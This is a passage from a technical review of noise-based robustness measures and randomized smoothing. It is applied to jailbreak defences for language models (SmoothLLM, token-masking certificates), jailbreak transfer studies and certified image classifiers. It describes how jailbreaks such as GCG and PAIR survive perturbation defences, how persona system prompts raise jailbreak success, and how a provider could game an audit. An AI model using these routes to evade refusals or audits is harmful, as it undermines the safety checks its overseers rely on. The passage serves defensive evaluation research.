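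Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If breaking the same suffix took 12 changes, α would be 0.09, and the ten-copy vote would stop the attack about once in a thousand tries. The edit rate therefore has to be high enough to break the most durable suffix the defender expects.

### How well the assumption holds

Taken literally, k-instability is a worst-case claim about every string of the same length, so a second working suffix that differed from the first in k or more places would refute it. The guarantee requires only the much weaker condition that random changes of this size fail.

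Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether they do, on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters, but it levelled off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after i random replacements was

0.292·e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

This gives 4.4% after six changes and never less than 1.3%. When the edits changed a block of neighbouring characters, the percentage fell more slowly and never below 4.3%.

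They therefore make a weaker assumption, that a jailbreak with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. In their example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, the defence edits 24 of the prompt's characters, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. Each copy is safe with probability at least 0.93. They suggest using ten copies to stop 95% of attacks, though by their formula two are enough to stop 99.5%.

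That figure is reliable only if the estimate of ε is. The formula requires the bound to hold for the particular suffix used in the attack, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any edit and the rest always break. The average success rate is 5%, so ε would be estimated as 0.05, but the defence stops only 95% of attacks no matter how many copies vote. Voting removes only the failures that depend on which characters were changed, so suffixes that survive any edit still succeed.

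Robey and colleagues' results also suggest that attacks survive perturbation more often than the test of suffixes implied. With two perturbed copies, the defence fails only if both still jailbreak the model. This happened for 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna when the defence replaced 10% of the characters, so at least 13.9% of single copies must have jailbroken the model. Some of these may have been wrongly counted as jailbreaks. At high edit rates, the models often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak. With more than six copies, the measured attack success rate on both models was below 1%.

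### Attacks that survive typos, and the cost to ordinary users

The guarantee does not cover jailbreaks that work through their meaning, such as PAIR, which rewords the request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR prompts generally lose effectiveness more slowly under edits than GCG suffixes and level off at a higher success rate.

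This weakness is hard to avoid because the defence is usable only if the model can still understand ordinary questions with typos. A model that can will usually understand a persuasive jailbreak with typos too.

Even light editing makes answers to ordinary questions worse. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters edited in each copy, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. The defence also has to run the model once for each copy instead of once per prompt.

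Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoids the loss of accuracy on a test of instruction following. It returns the model's answer to the unedited prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak. As described, this rule would give an attacker the jailbroken answer if even one copy led to a refusal, so it cannot explain the variant's reported robustness.

They also attacked SmoothLLM with suffixes optimized against a differentiable stand-in for it, and these did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is evidence that SmoothLLM withstands one adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for jailbreaks that survive perturbation, and PAIR shows that they exist.

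### A certificate based on hidden tokens

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens instead of changing characters. Their defence keeps the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) intact but gives the model only a random subset of the user's tokens. It runs the model on many such subsets and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. Ordinary models do badly on prompts with gaps, so the researchers first fine-tune the model on safety-related prompts with random tokens hidden, a step they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

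The aim is to certify that a refusal will stand even if an attacker replaces any r of the user's tokens. Suppose the prompt has n such tokens and the model sees v of them. The probability that none of the replaced tokens is visible is

u = C(n − r, v)/C(n, v)

In that case the model receives the same input as it would without the attack. The attacker can affect only the remaining share, 1 − u. At worst, the share of votes for refusal falls by 1 − u and the share for compliance rises by the same amount, so the refusal stands if it leads by more than 2(1 − u).

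The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and certification algorithm use a weaker one, a lead greater than 1 − 2u. A simple example shows that the weaker condition is wrong. Suppose a model refuses a request unless it sees one trigger word, and 70% of the tokens are visible. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the votes switch to compliance. The theorem still certifies the refusal, because u is 0.3 and the original lead of 1 exceeds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

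A lead cannot exceed 1, so the correct condition requires u > ½. At the recommended setting, with 70% of tokens visible, the method cannot certify robustness to even one replaced token. It can certify one with 30% visible and at most six with 10% visible. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at the 70% setting, but even the weaker condition would allow at most seven with their 100,000 samples.

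Settings that do support a guarantee reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.3% with 90% of tokens visible to 56.1% with 30% and 34.2% with 10%. The guarantee also covers only replaced tokens, so it does not apply to a suffix, which adds new ones.

The measured attack results do not depend on the theorem. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the defence reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. It is less clear how much the defence degrades ordinary answers, because the paper defines accuracy on harmless tasks as MMLU accuracy but reports 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting.

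### Instability as an alarm

Both defences are forms of randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's answer with a vote among its answers to noisy copies of the input. Disagreement among these answers can also signal an attack, and Robey and colleagues describe SmoothLLM as a way to detect adversarial inputs. If the model complies with a prompt as written but refuses most of the noisy copies, the prompt is suspicious.

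SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to nearly zero, and so did a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60% and the filter reduced it by 32%.

An alarm of this kind responds to prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance, whether or not they are attacks. It would miss a jailbreak well inside the region where the model complies, and it could flag a harmless but sensitive question that the model nearly refuses.

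### Refusals of plain requests

Refusals of plain harmful requests look much more stable than jailbreaks do. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 50 harmful requests on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, changing only the system prompt. They ran each prompt under default conditions and with five system prompts that each gave the model a personality. None of the plain requests succeeded on any model under any of the six conditions.

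The results changed a great deal when the same requests came inside jailbreak prompts. A system prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on the smaller Llama 2 model from 2% to 58%. One of the personalities lowered the success rate of another attack, on Llama 3.1, from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. Chance would produce some small increases among five attempts, since each request counts for two percentage points, but it cannot explain a difference of 28 requests.

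Everyday instructions had similar effects. One attack on the larger Llama 2 model succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% when the system prompt cast the model as a philosophy tutor, and 4% when the prompt cast it as a performance engineer. Park and colleagues also wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. These raised the average success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points over the original wording, but the ranking of the five personalities stayed the same. They did not reword the harmful requests.

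These tests generated the model's responses without random sampling. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Larsen in which random sampling changed safety decisions on about a quarter of prompts on average, so repeated sampling can also turn some refusals into compliance.

Distance from a boundary may explain why the system prompt affects jailbreaks but not plain requests. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, from the larger Llama 2 model's internal activations, whether a jailbreak would succeed. Across the six conditions, the average position along the classifier's axis correlated at 0.94 with the success rate, and at 0.61 when they applied the same axis to everyday role prompts. This resembles the random ReLU networks, in which inputs with outputs close to zero were the easiest to change.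 A plain request may lie so far on the refusal side that no personality prompt moves it across, while a jailbreak brings it close enough for small shifts to change the outcome.

If so, a stable refusal shows only that ordinary variation does not reach the boundary. The stability of plain refusals could not distinguish Mistral from the smaller Llama 2 model. Both refused every plain request under every condition, but under the same type of attack and default conditions, Mistral complied with 98% of the requests and Llama 2 with 2%.

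### Stable models that always break

Park and colleagues also propose a stability indicator for jailbreaks, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rate across the six conditions. A value of 1 means the success rate is the same in all six. The table gives their results for one attack.

| Model | Success rate by default | Range over six conditions | Stability indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
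| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 2–58% | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38–90% | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6–38% | 0.802 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72–88% | 0.881 |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92–100% | 0.950 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90–96% | 0.956 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94–98% | 0.977 |

The three most stable models are also the three that are jailbroken most often. An attack success rate close to 100% has little room to vary, so the stability indicator is high for a model that nearly always complies, just as it would be for one that nearly always refuses. Park and colleagues intend the indicator to supplement the success rate. Used alone, it would rank these models almost in reverse order of their resistance to jailbreaks, just as noise stability ranks a dictator above majority.

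### Predicting a model's success rate from its replies

A model's replies to a few prompts can predict how often known jailbreaks succeed on it. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, to models from 24 providers. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the models' replies were on average. They then predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate from the known rates of models with similar replies.

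They tested this on 79 models, using 50 to predict which of the other 29 were in the most susceptible quarter of models, and repeated the split 200 times. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 prompts, similarity between replies scored 0.87. Adding the share of those prompts that succeeded raised the score to 0.94.

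The combined method helps most when there are few attack prompts. Compared with counting successes, it reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

Replies to harmless prompts predicted success rates about as well as replies to a typical category of harmful ones, so the method does not seem to depend only on seeing which models refuse harmful prompts. Models that answer ordinary questions alike seem to have similar safety training, or at least similar results from it.

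The method predicts an average success rate over a fixed list of prompts that nobody optimized against the model under test. In this respect, the average is closer to corruption robustness than to adversarial risk. A model that resists 95% of the list may still be easy for an adaptive attacker to jailbreak. The average also depends on the system prompt. When Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, the jailbreak success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

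### Same data, different jailbreaks

Chang and colleagues tested whether two models with the same training would fail to refuse the same prompts. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed for pretraining. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then calculated the share of each model's replies to each prompt that were not refusals, and correlated these shares between each pair of models, correcting for sampling noise.

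The average correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data, so the particular run mattered much more than the data. Repeating a run with the same seed on other hardware gave a correlation of only 0.844, so it did not reproduce the run's weaknesses.

The differences are large enough to change which attack looks best. The prompts included 91 attack templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The most successful template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model in 2% of comparisons within a run and 25% between runs.

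Many jailbreaks still transfer between models. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained separately on the same data. An attacker with a long list of prompts would lose little by switching models, but a defender who blocked the few best attacks on one model could miss the best attacks on the other.

A single score per model, such as jailbreak success rate, total influence or noise sensitivity, cannot describe these differences. Two models with equal scores can have different weak points, and an attacker needs only one weak point.

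A score from one model is also a noisy measure of its training recipe. A single model's average success rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data, about as much as the data collections differed from one another. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23% of the time. The score still describes the model that was tested, but a company deploying that model would need to test again after retraining, even on the same data.

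These were small models from one family, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a correction based on human labels lowered that to 28%. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs remained when people labelled the replies of four of the models.

None of these studies measured total influence or noise stability, so they don't test whether either predicts jailbreak success. The 150 models would suit such a test because they share the same architecture and safety training but differ in their jailbreak success rates. Chang and colleagues have also released the weights and the judge's labels for every prompt.

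## Using the measures as a diagnostic: procedure, cost and ways to be misled

An evaluator can measure noise sensitivity and influence on any model that returns answers, without access to its weights. Four choices come first.

1. The output to test. It should have two values, such as refusal and compliance.
2. The inputs. These can be real prompts or images, or uniformly random strings.
3. The unit of change, such as a bit, an image patch or a token, and what replaces it.
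4. The noise rate.

The evaluator then draws an input, makes a noisy copy, runs the model on both and records whether the outputs differ. The share of pairs whose outputs differ is an estimate of the noise sensitivity. If a language model samples its words at random, the evaluator should also run it twice on each unedited prompt to see how often the output changes without noise.

### How many pairs

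Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size. With N independent pairs, the observed share is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

N = ln(40)/(2t²)

A margin of ±0.01 requires about 18,400 pairs, or 36,900 runs of the model, regardless of the input's length. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs.

For total influence, the evaluator flips one random coordinate of each input and multiplies the share of changed outputs by n, which also multiplies the error by n. For a function of 256 coordinates, estimating the total to within ±0.5 requires estimating the share to within about ±0.002. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 480,000 pairs, because the inequality allows for the worst case, a share near one half. If the total influence is 10, only about 4% of flips change the output, so the estimated share fluctuates less and about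 38,000 pairs are enough. An exact binomial interval accounts for this smaller fluctuation, so it is the better one to report.

Total influence alone does not show whether one coordinate dominates. Estimating all 256 influences to within ±0.01, with 95% confidence that they are all within that margin, takes about 46,200 inputs and 257 runs per input, or nearly 12 million runs.

These numbers assume independent pairs. An evaluator who edits each of 50 harmful requests 368 times has 18,400 pairs, but edits of the same request tend to produce the same result. If all edits of a request produced the same result, the margin would be ±0.19, the same as for 50 independent pairs.

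### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose random noise makes a model fail once in a million trials. A test with 18,400 pairs would miss the failure 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one would take about three million trials. If none of the 18,400 pairs fails, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.016%.

An adversary needs to find only one perturbation that changes the output. There are about 2.8 million ways to flip three bits of a 256-bit input. If exactly one of them changes the output, an evaluator who flips three random bits at a time needs about 8.3 million trials for a 95% chance of finding it. An attack that uses the network's gradients may find it in a few steps.

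### The Active Fourier Auditor

An auditor can estimate a model's largest Fourier coefficients and calculate the averages from them instead of sampling noisy pairs. In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) use this approach to estimate robustness and two kinds of fairness with one set of queries.

They define robustness as the probability that the output changes when each bit flips independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2, which is noise sensitivity. Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision, is the same probability when only a limited number of coordinates can flip. Group fairness is the difference in approval rates between two groups. For uniform bits, this difference is the size of the Fourier coefficient for the bit that records group membership. If a model approves 60% of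 one group and 45% of the other, that coefficient has size 0.15.

The search for large coefficients works by elimination.

1. Put all 2ⁿ sets of coordinates in one bucket. Their squared coefficients sum to 1.
2. Split the bucket into sets that contain the first coordinate and sets that do not.
3. Estimate the total weight of each new bucket from the model's outputs on pairs of inputs. The two inputs in a pair agree on the coordinates not yet used for splitting and are independent on the others.
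4. Discard every bucket whose weight is below a threshold, split the rest on the next coordinate, and continue until each bucket holds a single set.

The search keeps few buckets because the weights sum to 1. The method comes from work by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin in 1989 and by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour in 1993. *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) gives the guarantee that, with high probability, the search finds every coefficient of size θ or more and returns at most 4/θ² sets. For θ = 0.1, that is at most 400 sets, however many bits the input has.

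The search measures a dictator perfectly, because a dictator has only one nonzero coefficient, but it can miss weight spread over many small coefficients. The majority function on 1,001 bits has no coefficient larger than about 0.025. A search for coefficients of 0.1 or more would discard all of them and estimate the noise stability at ρ = 0.9 as 0, although the true value is about 0.71.

Ajarra and colleagues state that their auditor estimates robustness to within ε using a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, while direct sampling needs 1/ε². No method can achieve 1/ε for every classifier. Suppose a biased coin toss determined a classifier's output on each input. Each query would then reveal one toss, and estimating the coin's bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, whichever inputs the auditor picks. The theorem's bound also contains the factor 1 − 4c, where c is the sum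 of ρ^|S| over the sets the search discards. With ten bits and ρ = 0.3, this factor is negative unless the search keeps more than half of the 1,024 sets. For group fairness, their bound is the usual 1/ε².

Their formula for robustness sums ρ^|S|·ĥ(S)² over all sets S, where ĥ(S) is the model's Fourier coefficient. This sum is noise stability, but their definition describes noise sensitivity, so a higher score means more robustness to noise under the formula and less under the definition. They also apply the formula to any input distribution, but it can fail for biased bits. If a classifier returns a single input bit that is +1 three quarters of the time, the formula gives 0.85 at ρ = 0.8, while the true stability is 0.80.

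In the experiments, the auditor was more accurate than uniform random sampling. With 1,000 samples and a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the auditor's errors in estimating robustness were 0.016, 0.078 and 0.139 at ρ = 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The errors of uniform sampling were 0.033, 0.333 and 0.299. An average over 1,000 independent pairs should rarely be off by more than 0.04 if robustness is expressed as a probability, or 0.09 if it is expressed as a stability. The two largest errors of uniform sampling must therefore have some cause other than random sampling error, so the comparison does not show that the auditor needs fewer queries.

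The results for group fairness are more convincing. The auditor had the smaller error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though its advantage varied from 0.006 against 0.077 at its largest to 0.120 against 0.127 at its smallest.

The paper describes independent random flipping as the "worst case perturbation", but no adversary chooses the flips. An auditor who computed the robustness score exactly would still rate a dictator as more robust than majority. The list of coefficients is more useful than the score here, because a single coefficient of size 1 on one bit identifies a dictator.

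### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee from noise

In one case, a noise measurement does yield a worst-case guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If f gives that class with probability p > ½ on noisy copies of x, then g gives the same class everywhere within a distance of

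σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, this radius is 0.23. Ford and colleagues' half-space formula gives the same number for the distance from an image to the nearest error of f, but only if the boundary of f is flat. For g, the radius is guaranteed whatever the shape of f's boundary. For a given p at x, moving the input by a distance d lowers the probability of the class most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, the probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

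*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives a version for discrete inputs. Suppose the inputs are bits, noise flips each bit with probability 0.1, and an attacker flips one chosen bit. Let a be the probability that f gives the class when the attacked bit has its original value after noise, and b the probability when it has the opposite value. The vote for the class is 0.9a + 0.1b before the attack and 0.1a + 0.9b after it. In the worst case a is 1, and the class keeps its majority only if b is above 4/9. A vote above 94.4% therefore guarantees that no single flip can change the answer of g. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 99.4% for two flips and 99.93% for three.

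At this noise rate, a dictator's vote is 90% on every input, so the method rightly does not certify it. Certification depends on whether the vote on a single input is high enough to rule out a decisive bit, not on an average over inputs.

The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier g, so a company that measures these votes and then deploys f has no guarantee. An example is the 127-bit majority with scattered exceptions, on an input with 80 bits on one side and 47 on the other. At 10% noise, about 99.2% of noisy copies give the majority answer, and nearly all the others are exceptions. This vote certifies g against any single flip, but one well-chosen flip still changes f's output on the same input.

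To get the guarantee, the company must deploy g, which means running f many times for each answer. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Certifying a large radius takes many copies because it requires proof that failures are extremely rare. Even if all n copies agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), so 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

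An attack inside the certified radius can also make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to even, and that may be enough for the adversary.

### Certified accuracy, from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised this to 56% the same year by adversarially training the smoothed classifier.

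Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with the exact answer on black-and-white MNIST digits, where it is feasible to check every possible flip of one or two pixels. They certified 92.1% of digits against one flip and 77.4% against two, while the true robust accuracy was 95.4% and 92.6%, respectively. The certificate is pessimistic because it must hold for every classifier that could produce the same vote.

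Recent work has concentrated on reducing computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most runs of the network with a calculation. They approximate the network by a linear function near the input, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and sample from that distribution. This was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing on small devices. Their confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling the approximate distribution, although they describe the result as a formal guarantee. A network's output can be nearly constant very close to an image and change abruptly slightly farther away, and a linear approximation would not detect the change.

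Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explicitly weaken the guarantee. They run the slow certificate only on a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs and use the results to set a threshold for a faster test, which accepts a new input if the network is confident enough on one noisy copy. The guarantee is that, on average, an attack changes the answer on at most 5% of future inputs without the test rejecting them. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 56.1% of images correctly with 2,000 runs each, while the faster test accepted 48.5% correctly with 51 runs each, 50 of which determine the label. At a radius of 0.5, the gap was wider, at 47.6% versus 28.0%.

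The guarantee has the weakness of an average, because it assumes that the clean inputs are typical. It holds however the adversary alters each input, but a spammer or jailbreaker also chooses the clean input and can keep to the kinds on which the test fails. The guarantee's 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. On a news classification task where the attacker may insert five tokens, the test approved only 4.5% of texts, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong.

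*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to inputs that combine continuous and discrete parts, such as an image paired with text. For refusals, the certificates Cheng and colleagues report do not follow from their proof, and SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack.

### When a low reading is misleading

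Uniformly random inputs can make a model look more or less stable than it is in use. The Fourier search queries arbitrary combinations of bits, so if a dataset has one bit for "under 25" and another for "over 45", a quarter of the inputs describe a person who is both. The model's answers to these inputs are little evidence of how it treats real applicants. A provider who wanted to pass an audit could also detect impossible inputs and return the same answer to all of them. Real inputs with added noise are safer, provided people check a sample of the noisy copies to see whether the correct answer has changed.

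Noise sensitivity can also be misleadingly low when a model gives almost every prompt the same output. If a model refuses 99% of the prompts in the test, two unrelated prompts get different decisions only 2% of the time. A noise sensitivity of 1.5% would then look low, although it is three quarters of the value expected if noise erased all information about the prompt. Dividing the noise sensitivity by 2α(1 − α), where α is the share of the rarer output, corrects for this.

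A model may also have been trained on the same noise that the evaluator uses. Cohen and colleagues deliberately train their base classifiers this way, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. This is legitimate for smoothing because the theorem holds for any base classifier, but it can mislead a diagnostic by lowering the measured noise sensitivity far more than it increases the adversarial distance. Testing with a second type of noise that the developer did not use gives some protection.

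Finally, an average can hide a group of fragile inputs. A noise sensitivity of 1% could mean that the output changes 1% of the time for every input, or that it changes half the time for 2% of inputs and never for the rest. Two noisy copies of each input are enough to tell these cases apart. With 18,400 inputs, both copies would change the output for about 2 inputs in the first case and about 92 in the second.

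### Compared with attacks and verification

| Method | Typical cost | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise sensitivity to ±0.01 | 36,900 runs in total | An average over inputs and random changes |
| AutoAttack on images | Up to about 2,000 steps per image | Failures of the deployed model |
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 to 100,000 runs per input | A guarantee for the averaged classifier on that input |
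| Calibrated cheap test | 51 runs per input | A guarantee on average over inputs |
| Verification of a specially built network | 1 run per input | A guarantee for the network itself on that input |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) lists AutoAttack's settings as four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts. For 1,000 images, this can come to two million steps, about 50 times as much computation as the noise test. But every success produces a concrete adversarial example, which no noise measurement provides.

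On language models, noise tests may not be cheaper than attacks. According to Robey, the PAIR attack finds a successful jailbreak in 34 seconds on average and costs about three cents. An evaluator could attack hundreds of requests for the price of 36,900 model runs. Certificates take far more computation. Cheng and colleagues spent about 450 GPU-hours on theirs.

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit, provided both are measured on the same classifier and the same inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy. Part of that gap exists because the attack figure is a percentage of the inputs the classifier originally got right, while the certified figure is a percentage of all inputs.

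Verification used to work only on small networks. By 2026, networks built so that their outputs can change only slowly had reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, as Zargarbashi and colleagues report. Smoothing reaches 56.1%, but certifying one of these networks takes one run, and the certificate applies to the network that the developer deploys. The developer has to choose such an architecture before training, so the method cannot assess an existing model of another kind.

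Noise measurements are most useful for choosing which inputs to attack first when compute is limited. Within one network, the inputs whose predictions change most often under noise tend to be the closest to the decision boundary. Accuracy under noise can also show when a defence has only hidden the network's gradients.

### A study that could validate the diagnostic

To test whether noise sensitivity or influence predicts which models are more fragile, researchers would need many models with nearly the same accuracy. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent models. Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds are not fully independent, so the collection should cover many recipes, including ordinary, noise and adversarial training.

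The outcome should be the adversarial distance of each input, rather than accuracy at one attack size. The attacks should be adapted to each model's defences and include methods that do not use gradients. On small binarized networks, exact counting can show how often the attacks miss the nearest adversarial example.

The researchers would fix the noise rates and the definitions of the measures before running any attack. They would first predict the average adversarial distance from accuracy, confidence and gradient size. They would then add noise sensitivity or influence and see how much the prediction error falls. Gradient size belongs in the baseline because it takes little computation and, for small noise, largely determines how much the output varies. The test should use models from training recipes that were not used to fit the prediction. Otherwise, the measures could reduce the error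 merely by distinguishing models that had adversarial training from those that did not.

The study should also include models with known weaknesses, such as a classifier that relies on one feature, one with a hidden trigger, and one that trained on the test noise. A measure that predicts distance well among ordinary models but gives these three good robustness scores could still help to rank candidates during development, but it would not be safe for approving a model that someone may have reason to attack.
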